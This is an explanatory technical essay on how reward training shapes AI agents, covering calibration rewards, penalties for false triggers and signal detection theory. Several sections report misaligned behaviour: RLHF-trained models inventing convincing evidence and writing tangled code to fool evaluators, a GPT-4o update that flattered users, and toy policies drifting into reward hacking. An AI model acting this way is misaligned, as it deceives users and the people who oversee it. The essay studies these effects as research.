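The paper's abstract says that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but in these results it does so only on tests unlike the training data. On HotpotQA, training only for correctness improved ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, but this was because the model was right more often. It was still wrong 37% of the time, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, as one would expect from a model that always states complete certainty. Users therefore could not use its stated confidence to decide which answers to trust.

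The combined reward fixed most of this on HotpotQA, with a small drop in accuracy. In a separate maths experiment, ECE was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 with the correctness reward, with almost the same accuracy (72.7% and 72.9%). The benefit was smaller on other kinds of test, where ECE was still high at 0.21. Training the model to imitate written examples of uncertainty first reduced ECE outside maths to 0.18, but also reduced accuracy there from 50.9% to 43.8%.

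Asking for caution in the prompt did much less than changing the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained for both correctness and calibration to skip that analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09.

The combined reward still doesn't teach the model to decline to answer. If the model reports its confidence accurately, an answer with a 1% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.0001, so answering is still worthwhile. Someone has to decide what to do with an answer marked 1%. A refund assistant, for example, would need a rule outside the model that blocks any refund below a set confidence.

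The method doesn't always work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tried a similar reward on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Over 437 training steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. This shows that the reward doesn't automatically produce good calibration, but it may still be able to, since the team had tuned these runs only lightly.

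One possible reason is the limit that probably affected the search agents. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that GRPO learns only from the confidence values the model states during training. If every rollout states about 90%, no rollout earns a reward for stating 40%. A related problem appeared when He and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with Damani's reward. The model stated confidence only in steps of ten percentage points, so a rule outside the model couldn't separate answers at 82% from answers at 88%.

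### When people's approval is the reward

Many questions have no answer key, so developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model to predict what people will approve of and then uses that model's scores to train the assistant. Approval is a proxy for correctness, but people can approve of a wrong answer that looks right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training makes errors harder to spot. Their models either answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers, or wrote programs. For the story questions, the team used two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on people's judgments of such arguments. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how people had checked code in a pilot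 study. Evaluators then had three minutes per story question or ten minutes per program to judge whether the output was correct.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
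| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so the rise in approval was a hollow gain in the sense of Section 1. A side measure also worsened, because evaluators became less able to catch mistakes. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

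For a while this was the clearest experimental evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training program cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the right answer. The reward models never saw the story. Because the assistant usually couldn't know the answer and the reward models couldn't check it, the assistant could mainly learn to argue persuasively.

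Chandna and colleagues reran the story experiment with the general reward model, restoring the full stories and using a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had slipped from about 52% to 50%. In another run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning step but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the models learned so little, but it can't be the whole reason accuracy fell in the original run, although Chandna and colleagues say it is.

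They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with people. The programming result may have a similar weakness, since the training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which could encourage dense code. Wen's figures are still good evidence that training with a reward that isn't checked against the facts can teach a model to be convincing. They provide little evidence of how often this happens when developers give the model and the reward the information they need.

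More recent work gives larger penalties for wrong answers to questions that people find hard to check. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, collected 2,728 questions about images and separated errors that people notice easily from errors they tend to miss. When they trained three models with these penalties, accuracy on the questions with hard-to-notice errors was 5.8 to 9.7 percentage points higher than after training for accuracy alone.

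### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A similar problem occurred on a far larger scale in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it was too sycophantic. A sycophantic assistant tries to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

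The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Such ratings can favour an assistant that agrees with the user.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. None of its release evaluations measured sycophancy.

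The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both used some of the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate agreeable answers highly, the reward makes such answers more common, and they then look like an improvement in the trial. An independent check would have needed a different measure, such as whether the assistant still disagreed with users who were wrong.

OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases. Its account doesn't include sycophancy scores from before and after the update, or separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes, which involved memory and fresher data. The case is therefore better evidence that good approval scores can hide a problem than that rewarding approval caused this one.

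## How can a reward raise a behaviour it does not reward?

Most rewards in the experiments so far gave no credit for false triggers or wrong answers, and some deducted points for them. These mistakes could become more common anyway because GRPO scores each rollout as a whole. If a rollout earns a high score for a well-timed action but also contains an unwanted refund, the update makes both more likely.

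### The basic result

Consider one moment in a call, and a simple policy that keeps a separate probability $p(a)$ for each possible output $a$. Let $r(a)$ be the output's reward, $\bar{r}$ the policy's average reward, and $s(a)$ the number of false triggers in the output. As in GRPO, each update favours outputs that score above average:

$$p_{\text{new}}(a) = p(a)\,[1 + \eta\,(r(a) - \bar{r})]$$

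Here $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The average number of false triggers is the sum of $p(a)\,s(a)$ over all outputs, so one update changes it by

$$\eta \sum_a p(a)\, s(a)\, (r(a) - \bar{r}) = \eta \, \text{Cov}(r, s).$$

The covariance, $\text{Cov}(r, s)$, is the average of $r \times s$ minus the product of their averages. It is positive when false triggers tend to occur in high-reward outputs. False triggers then become more common, even if they add nothing to the reward. They become rarer if they tend to occur in low-reward outputs.

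GRPO compares rollouts only with others from the same situation. So if angry callers bring out both more well-timed actions and more false triggers than calm callers do, that alone doesn't make false triggers rise.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a more general version. Let $\omega(a)$ be the new probability of output $a$ divided by its old probability. The average of $s$ then changes by exactly $\text{Cov}(\omega, s)$ under any update rule, provided that the new policy uses only outputs the old one could produce. This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a population. Selective breeding can likewise change traits that were not selected. From 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and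 spotted coats.

Soubki and colleagues checked the result in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action had a hidden quality that set its chance of a reward. Some actions also had a trait that didn't affect the reward but was more or less common among good actions. Training a policy with GRPO made the trait spread if it was more common among good actions and decline if it was less common, but training could not produce a trait that no action had.

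The general version is an identity, so it holds for any change that has already happened. Using it to predict a change requires an assumption about how the reward will set $\omega$, such as the simple update rule above.

### Four rollouts and a penalty

Suppose the refund assistant can respond to a caller in four ways, each with a probability of 25%. The reward is the number of well-timed actions. The last column gives the probabilities after one update with $\eta = 0.2$.

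| Rollout | Well-timed actions | False triggers | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Pulls up the account | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| Pulls up the account and starts an unwanted refund | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| Pulls up the account, sends a return label and starts an unwanted refund | 2 | 1 | 30% |

The average reward is 1 and the average number of false triggers is 0.5. Multiplying reward by false triggers for each of the four rollouts gives 0, 0, 1 and 2, which average 0.75, so the covariance is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. False triggers rise from 0.50 to 0.55 per rollout. The two middle rows show that the unwanted refund earns no reward itself. False triggers still rise because the refund appears in the highest-scoring rollout and not in the lowest-scoring one.

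The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for each false trigger, and Soubki and colleagues suggest one of this form. Let $T$ be the number of well-timed actions, $F$ the number of false triggers and $\lambda$ the penalty. The reward is $T - \lambda F$, and its covariance with false triggers is

$$\text{Cov}(T - \lambda F,\, F) = \text{Cov}(T, F) - \lambda \,\text{Var}(F),$$

where $\text{Var}(F)$, the variance, measures how much the number of false triggers varies between rollouts. False triggers therefore fall only if

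$$\lambda > \frac{\text{Cov}(T, F)}{\text{Var}(F)}.$$

In the example, the variance is also 0.25, so the penalty has to exceed 1. When each rollout has at most one false trigger, this minimum is the difference in average reward between rollouts with a false trigger and rollouts without one. Here those averages are 1.5 and 0.5.

A penalty can also be too large. Well-timed actions increase only if $\lambda$ is below $\text{Var}(T) / \text{Cov}(T, F)$, which is 2 in the example.

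| Penalty | Change in well-timed actions | Change in false triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| 0.2 | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| 1 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +0.025 | −0.025 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.05 |

A penalty of 0.2 slows the rise in false triggers by a fifth but doesn't stop it. ProActor's fixed weights, 0.05 for timing and 0.01 for false triggers, have the same ratio, though that reward consisted mostly of AC. With a penalty between 1 and 2, timing improves while false triggers fall. Such a range exists whenever the two measures are positively but not perfectly correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, no penalty could improve both unless the policy produced a new kind of rollout.

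### Why the minimum penalty changes during training

The covariance and the variance both depend on which rollouts the policy currently produces, so the minimum penalty changes as the policy does. If the example also includes a fifth response, in which the assistant pulls up the account, sends the label and starts no refund, and all five are equally likely, the minimum penalty is 0.5. This is half what it was, because acting well is now less closely associated with acting wrongly. A penalty of 0.3 is too low at first, and false triggers rise from 40% of rollouts to about 41%. As training continues, the fifth response displaces the others, and false triggers eventually drop below 20%.

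The minimum penalty can also rise. Suppose the original policy stops producing the second response, which is the only successful one without a false trigger, and the other three are equally likely. The minimum then rises from 1 to 1.5, so a penalty of 1.2 would no longer work. Some methods therefore adjust the penalty automatically.

Chance can determine which responses a policy comes to favour. The research group Geodesic simulated a policy with two equally good solutions and one worse one. The two good solutions started out equally likely, but the policy usually came to favour whichever it sampled more often in the first few steps. Runs from the same starting point ended with different policies, and they differed more when each update used fewer samples and took a larger step.

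Soubki and colleagues found some evidence in a real language model that the starting correlation matters only for a while. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on school maths problems and tracked 15 internal features, which are recurring patterns in the model's activations. Features that correlated with correct answers before training generally became stronger, and negatively correlated ones became weaker. But these changes levelled off after about three to five updates, while the model's accuracy kept improving.

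### Rare and poorly detected false triggers

If 1% of rollouts contain a false trigger, 96% of groups of four contain none. In those groups the penalty has no effect on the update, which responds only to timing. Rarity doesn't change the minimum penalty, because it weakens the penalty and the timing reward's indirect effect on false triggers equally. But rarity makes the signal noisy, because a batch of 1,000 rollouts would have only about ten with a false trigger, and chance can decide whether those ten look better or worse than the rest.

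Poor detection does raise the minimum. Suppose a judge flags a share $h$ of the rollouts that contain a false trigger and, by mistake, a share $m$ of those that don't. If its errors have nothing to do with timing, the penalty's effect shrinks by a factor of $h - m$, and the condition becomes

$$\lambda > \frac{1}{h - m} \cdot \frac{\text{Cov}(T, F)}{\text{Var}(F)}.$$

If the judge catches half of the false triggers and wrongly flags 10% of clean rollouts, the minimum penalty in the four-rollout example rises from 1 to 2.5. If it flags false triggers and clean rollouts equally often, no penalty works. This may be one reason ProActor's timing rubric didn't lower false triggers, since its judge wasn't given the reference actions.

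A judge's errors may well depend on timing. An early refund that looks helpful is harder to recognise as unwanted than a clumsy one. The penalty would then fall mainly on clumsy false triggers, and the policy would learn to produce plausible ones.

### Adding rewards before normalising them

In He and colleagues' experiments, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation erased the size of the penalty. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this division causes a similar problem when developers add several rewards together. If one of two rollouts earns two equal rewards and the other earns neither, the advantages are the same as if the first had earned only one.

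Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens a penalty. In the four-rollout example, the timing reward alone has a standard deviation of 0.71, and subtracting a penalty of 0.2 lowers this to 0.64. Dividing by the smaller number makes the whole update larger, so the penalty slows the rise in false triggers by 12% instead of 20%.

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group and only then adds them up:

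$$A = w_T \, \frac{T - \text{mean}(T)}{\text{std}(T)} - w_F \, \frac{F - \text{mean}(F)}{\text{std}(F)}$$

(This is their formula for one reward and one penalty. They then rescale the advantages across the whole batch, which doesn't change the advantages' direction.) For the simple policy, false triggers therefore fall if the ratio of the penalty's weight to the timing weight exceeds the correlation between $T$ and $F$. In the example the correlation is 0.71, so a weight of 0.2 is still too small, although it now slows the rise by 28%. A correlation can't exceed 1, so giving timing and false triggers equal weight is always enough to stop the rise within a group. Developers no longer have to work out how large the penalty for a false trigger should be in the reward's own units.

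Liu and colleagues didn't test this on false triggers. Their first experiment rewarded small Qwen2.5 models for correct tool calls and for using the right output format. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2% accuracy on a tool-use benchmark and used the right format 76.3% of the time after GRPO, compared with 32.8% and 80.7% after GDPO. The benchmark includes requests that none of the tools fits, but the main results average these with the other requests.

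Removing the division altogether had worked for He and colleagues, but here it left the model using the right format 0% of the time. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without rescaling, the format reward may have been too small to matter.

The second experiment rewarded maths models for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens, with equal weight. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters on the AIME 2024 competition.

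| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward for correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Accuracy fell under both methods even though the reward included it. Short answers are much easier to produce than correct ones, and on hard problems the two goals conflict. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 made little difference, and the share of long answers clearly rose only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only to correct answers helped more. With this change, accuracy under GDPO ended slightly above its starting value, but the test has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

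The equivalent for the refund assistant would be to reward timing only in rollouts with no false trigger. In the four-rollout example, only the second response would then earn a reward. False triggers would fall, but the average number of well-timed actions wouldn't change in the first update, because the response with two well-timed actions would earn no reward.

A third experiment, on programming, shows that an unrewarded measure can also improve. Before training, 29.7% of the model's programs for one set of contest problems crashed or failed to compile. After GRPO training that rewarded passing tests and writing short answers, the share fell to 14.1%, presumably because programs with bugs pass fewer tests. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for running without errors, it fell to 3.9% with GRPO and 2.5% with GDPO, and pass rates hardly fell.

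### What the basic result leaves out

Language models follow a slightly different update rule from the simple one. Geodesic's simulations use a softmax policy, which, like a language model, turns raw scores into probabilities. In these simulations, an output's raw score changes by its advantage multiplied by its probability, so common outputs gain more than rare ones.

This can reverse the basic result. Suppose a policy gives a careful response 80% of the time, a hasty one 15% and a useless one 5%, and only the careful and hasty responses earn a reward, of 1 each. The hasty response scores above average, so its covariance with the reward is positive and it would spread under the simple rule. Under the softmax rule it declines, because the careful response grows faster and takes probability from it. If the hasty response starts at 80% and the careful one at 15%, the careful one declines. The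 agent's behaviour before training can therefore matter as much as the reward.

In another of Geodesic's simulations, however, policies that rarely hacked at the start learned the honest solution first, then switched to hacking when training went on long enough. The hacking solution always earned a reward of 1, while the honest one earned 0.8 on average. Geodesic stresses that these toy models don't prove that language models behave the same way.

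A bigger omission is weight sharing. The simple policy stores separate probabilities for each situation, whereas a neural network uses the same weights in all of them. So training on calls about broken zips also changes what the assistant does when someone asks how to wash a jacket, even if no training call was about washing. The Price equation still holds for the washing call, but reward no longer determines $\omega$ there, because the assistant never received a reward for that call.

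In their main experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint such as "Another person suggested D." They rewarded only correct answers, and the hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. They then tested the model on 512 questions where every hint was wrong.

Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models whose hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time ended up ignoring them, as did models trained without hints. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so the results fit the idea that hint-following becomes more common when it correlates with reward.

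Following a wrong hint always loses the reward, so a policy with separate probabilities for each question would have learned to ignore wrong hints, even in the run where half the hints were right. The network instead learned a general habit of copying hints because copying increased its reward on average. Since the habit was useful during training, the experiment is better evidence that habits spread between situations than that a useless behaviour can spread along with a useful one.

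*Physics of RL* presents a toy model of training in many environments at once. A policy can solve each task with a skill specific to that task or by reasoning about how the grader will score it, and learning in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. As the number of environments grows, reasoning about the grader tends to dominate, even if it starts out very rare, provided that it gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do. By analogy, an assistant trained on many kinds of call might pick up a general habit of acting early instead of learning when each action is due. Some of the model's assumptions are admittedly unrealistic, such as that getting better at one approach never helps with the other.

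Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace such qualitative arguments with measurements. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework to identify which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning pipelines.

Training scores don't always show which habit an agent has learned. Geodesic simulated policies that mixed two motives, one aligned with the developers' aims and one not. Both motives led to the same actions in training, so runs that started with different mixtures had identical training curves. In new situations, only the runs that started with more of the aligned motive did well. Similarly, a refund assistant might act early because it recognises the signs that a refund is due, or because it treats any complaint as a reason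 to pay. If every training call with a complaint ends in a refund, its training scores will be the same either way.

Shared weights also make it harder to choose a penalty. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) uses an economic model in which training in some situations shifts an agent's bias, and the shifted bias then determines how the agent acts everywhere else. The best training in this model over-corrects. For the refund assistant, that would mean teaching it to be more cautious on the training calls than anyone wants it to be there. But this result depends on how the bias can change. If the trainer plans for sufficiently bad cases, under-correcting or not training at all can be better.

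Desirable traits can also spread beyond the scenarios in which they are rewarded. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward such traits in realistic scenarios, and the improvement carried over to other areas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models ...* OpenAI says one kind of scenario tests whether a model admits uncertainty instead of overstating a scientific conclusion.

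It is hard to predict how the effects of training will spread. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put agents through more than 100 training sequences, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that the most noticeable features of the environments drove how behaviour generalised. In *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, megasilverfist (2026) describes a contest to predict how training a model to show more or less of one tendency would change 23 others. The best forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.3 with the results, where the highest possible score was 0.85. The contest used supervised fine-tuning, so forecasts for reinforcement learning could be more or less accurate. Soubki and colleagues recommend measuring unwanted traits throughout training,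 not only at the final checkpoint.

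## Did the agent's judgement get worse, or did it only need less evidence to act?

An agent can start making more false triggers for two reasons. It may have become worse at telling calls that need a refund from calls that don't, or it may tell them apart as well as before but act on weaker evidence. The second problem is much easier to fix, because developers can restore the old behaviour after training by raising the threshold for issuing a refund. If the agent has become worse at telling the calls apart, a higher threshold still reduces false triggers, but it blocks more of the correct refunds than it would have before.

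The false trigger rate alone can't show whether the agent's judgement got worse or its threshold for acting fell. In the group-conversation experiment from Section 2, almost all of the change seems to have been in the threshold. The published results for ProActor don't settle the question, although some of them look like the effect of a lower threshold.

### Evidence and a threshold

Signal detection theory came from engineering, and psychologists adapted it to study the limits of the senses, such as whether a person can detect a faint signal. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes the theory's simplest version. Each case supplies some amount of evidence on a single scale. Cases with a signal tend to supply more than cases with only noise, but the two distributions overlap, so no cut-off separates them perfectly. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence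 exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. The distance between the means of the two distributions, written $d'$, measures discrimination, which psychologists call sensitivity.

For the refund assistant, the signal is that a refund is due. Suppose a refund is due at 20 of 100 moments. The evidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. At first, it averages 0 when no refund is due and 1.5 when one is, a separation of 1.5. The assistant's threshold also starts at 1.5.

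| Assistant | Separation | Threshold | Hits out of 20 | False alarms out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.5 | 1.5 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| Lower threshold | 1.5 | 1.0 | 13.8 | 12.7 |
| Lower threshold, better discrimination | 2.0 | 1.0 | 16.8 | 12.7 |
| Lower threshold, worse discrimination | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 12.7 |

In the second row, the assistant has learned nothing about refunds. It gets more hits and more false alarms only because it acts on weaker evidence. In the third row, it judges better but still causes more than twice as many false alarms as at the start. False alarms are equally common in the last three rows, so only the hits show which assistant improved and which got worse.

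The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from very high to very low. If the assistant is guessing, the curve is a straight diagonal line. Better discrimination bends it towards the corner where the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero. Changing only the threshold moves the assistant along the same curve, while a change in discrimination gives it a different curve.

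If both distributions are normal with the same spread, one point is enough to identify the curve:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the share of no-refund moments that produce a false alarm, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. In the refund table in Section 1, $H$ rose from 60% to 90% and $F$ from 5% to 15%, so $d'$ rose from 1.90 to 2.32. The assistant became better at recognising due refunds, even though the share of its refunds that were unwanted rose from 25% to 40%.

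There is good reason to expect rewards to move the threshold, because observers can adjust it to the payoffs for hits and false alarms, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains. In the example, the best threshold is 1.5 if the penalty for a false alarm is 0.77 times the reward for a hit, and 1.0 if the penalty is only 0.36 times that reward. Roughly halving the relative penalty for false alarms would therefore more than double the number of false alarms, even if training worked perfectly.

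Research on attention shows how easy it is to confuse the two explanations. People who watch for rare targets detect fewer of them over time, and researchers have persistently equated this decline with a loss of sensitivity. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that people would also detect fewer targets if they became more cautious. Researchers could tell the two apart by counting false alarms, which should rise if sensitivity drops and fall if caution grows. But in many of these tasks people make almost no false alarms to begin with, so the number has little room to fall.

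Experiments on agents have the same difficulty when rates are close to 0% or 100%. On Home Loan, GPT-5.1 with reasoning had an FTR of 0.0003, so extra caution could hardly lower it. Yin and colleagues' trained model hallucinated on 100% of requests with a distractor tool, which could mean a very low threshold for acting, no discrimination at all, or both.

### The price of acting sooner

An agent receives evidence one turn at a time in a conversation, so it also has to decide how long to wait before acting. Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that studies this problem, in which something changes at an unknown time and an observer tries to raise an alarm soon afterwards without raising many false ones. For the refund assistant, the change happens at the turn when a refund becomes due.

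The standard method is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) rule, which Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, write as

$$W_{n+1} = \max\big(0,\; W_n + \log L(X_{n+1})\big).$$

$X_{n+1}$ is the latest turn, and $L$ is how many times likelier that turn would be if a refund were due than if none were. The running total $W$ can't fall below zero, so a long uneventful stretch doesn't count against later evidence. The observer raises the alarm when $W$ reaches the threshold. Here is an invented call:

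| Turn | What the caller does | Evidence | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says hello | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | Reports a broken zip | +1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | Asks whether a repair is possible | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Finds the receipt | +0.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | Turns down a repair and a replacement | +1.7 | 3.2 |

The assistant starts the refund at turn 5 with a threshold of 3 and at turn 2 with a threshold of 1. At the lower threshold, it would also start a refund for every similar caller who later accepts the repair.

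E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that it is close to the best possible rule when false alarms are rare, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard, according to *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) and Veeravalli and Banerjee. Lorden's standard is the average delay under the worst possible timing and history. The smallest delay that any rule can achieve is approximately

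$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D},$$

where $\gamma$ is the average number of turns between false alarms while no refund is due. $D$ is the average evidence that each turn supplies once a refund is due, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The reasoning is fairly simple. To keep false alarms down to one in $\gamma$ turns, the threshold has to be about $\ln \gamma$, and the running total climbs towards it by about $D$ per turn.

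Suppose each turn supplies 0.5 nats of evidence and the developers accept one false alarm per 100 turns. The delay is about 4.6 / 0.5 = 9.2 turns. To halve it to 4.6 turns with the same evidence, they have to accept ten times as many false alarms, or one every 10 turns. Home Loan calls average 47 turns. In a call of that length where nothing becomes due, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise from about 38% to about 99%.

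The agent could also halve the delay by getting twice as much evidence from each turn. At 1 nat per turn, it would act after 4.6 turns and still raise only one false alarm per 100. So if an agent acts sooner without raising more false alarms, it has become better at reading the conversation, but if its false alarms also increase, it may have learned nothing about when to act.

These numbers are rough because the formula becomes accurate only as false alarms become rare, and one every ten turns isn't rare. The simplest version also assumes that turns are independent and that the observer knows both distributions, and neither is true of a phone call.

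Quickest change detection counts every alarm before the change as false, but ProActor's FTR leaves out triggers that merely come too early. FTR therefore omits the kind of error that this theory is mainly about.

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied the theory to detecting when a language model starts making things up, and compared detectors in a way that could also work for agents. Itkin set each detector's threshold to give about one false alarm per 100 tokens (word fragments), then measured how many tokens passed before a correct alarm. A simple linear detector took 31 tokens. A more flexible detector that still scored each token separately took 18, and a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, took 11 to 13. Because all the detectors had the same false alarm rate, the faster ones were not faster because of a lower threshold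 that allowed more false alarms. Most of the improvement came from scoring each token better.

All the delays were far above the theoretical minimum of about 1.3 tokens. They also cover only the hallucinations the detectors caught, which were fewer than a third. A measure that includes the misses gives 56 to 66 tokens. An agent's refunds could similarly look prompt on average if nobody counted the refunds it never started.

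### The same exchange without reward training

If a lower threshold can explain faster action and more false triggers, they should also appear together without training on a reward. ProActor's baselines show that they often do. Ding and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and the untrained Qwen model with three prompts. The first asked for actions directly, the second asked the model to reason first, and the third added a running record of past actions to the second. They also fine-tuned Qwen on the reference labels in two ways. These are the results for GPT-5.1 and Qwen on ABCD+.

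| Model | PT | FTR | RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, direct | 0.202 | 0.046 | 0.419 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning | 0.164 | 0.017 | 0.214 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning and record | 0.187 | 0.065 | 0.281 |
| Qwen, direct | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.515 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 0.184 | 0.031 | 0.279 |
| Qwen, reasoning and record | 0.192 | 0.043 | 0.359 |
| Qwen, supervised, LoRA | 0.210 | 0.091 | 0.531 |
| Qwen, supervised, all weights | 0.114 | 0.003 | 0.130 |

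Asking GPT-5.1 to reason lowered PT by 19% and FTR by 64%. Adding the record then raised PT by 14% and FTR by 292%. The model's weights did not change, yet this rise in FTR was larger than the 247% that Ding and colleagues report for training on the timing rubric.

In twelve of the sixteen such prompt changes across the four models and two datasets, PT and FTR moved in the same direction, as they would if the prompt had moved a threshold. Some of these changes in PT, however, were no larger than the variation between runs. The other four need a different explanation. Adding the record to Gemini's prompt on ABCD+ made both measures worse, and so did asking Qwen to reason on Home Loan. Asking for reasoning improved both measures for Gemini on Home Loan and, very slightly, for Claude on ABCD+.

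A lower threshold for acting doesn't fully explain even GPT-5.1's 292% rise. Its PT and FTR were both worse with the record than with the direct prompt, with PT lower and FTR higher. If FTR divides by ready actions only, the comparison is closer, at about 0.018 false triggers per prediction with the record and 0.019 with the direct prompt. But a developer could then pick at random between the direct and reasoning prompts for each turn and get a PT of about 0.200, compared with 0.187 for the record, at the same rate of false triggers. Ding and colleagues similarly think the record mostly makes models act more often without making their decisions more stable.

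On ABCD+, training on the timing rubric left Qwen's PT and FTR within 10% of the table's values for untrained Qwen with the direct prompt. Days of training therefore had about the same effect on timing and false triggers as leaving out the reasoning step, which is what we would expect if training had lowered the threshold for acting. The trained model did match the reference actions better, with an AC of 0.426 against 0.295. The same comparison isn't possible on Home Loan, where no prompt raised untrained Qwen's PT above 0.018, compared with 0.085 after training.

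The two supervised models ended up at opposite extremes, although both learned to imitate the same labels and neither received a reward for acting early. The LoRA version marked 53% of its predictions ready, while the version with all its weights retrained marked only 13%. The LoRA version's FTR was about 27 times as high. Ding and colleagues suggest that LoRA had the capacity to learn when to act but not which action to choose, and that full fine-tuning had the reverse problem. The AC values fit this, at 0.272 for LoRA and 0.482 for full fine-tuning. But the learning rate also differed by a factor of ten between the runs, and no run changed only the learning rate or only the training method, so I wouldn't rely on this explanation.

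The supervised results show that a high FTR isn't unique to reward training. The LoRA version also had a lower PT and a higher FTR than untrained Qwen with the direct prompt, which suggests that imitation training made its discrimination worse.

All of these comparisons use PT and FTR as imperfect stand-ins for hits and false alarms. Both are shares of the agent's own predictions, though FTR may instead be a share of its ready actions. An agent that stopped listing doubtful pending actions would therefore raise its PT without starting any more refunds.

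### Tests that separate the two explanations

Some results need no special test. If hits rise and false alarms fall, discrimination has improved, and if the reverse happens, it has got worse. In Xu and colleagues' work on tool reliability, the pass rate rose slightly while hallucinated calls fell by almost two thirds. Raising a threshold can't do that, because a stricter agent on the same curve gets fewer hits. (The pass rate is only an approximate hit rate, since it also depends on how well the model uses a tool once it has called it.)

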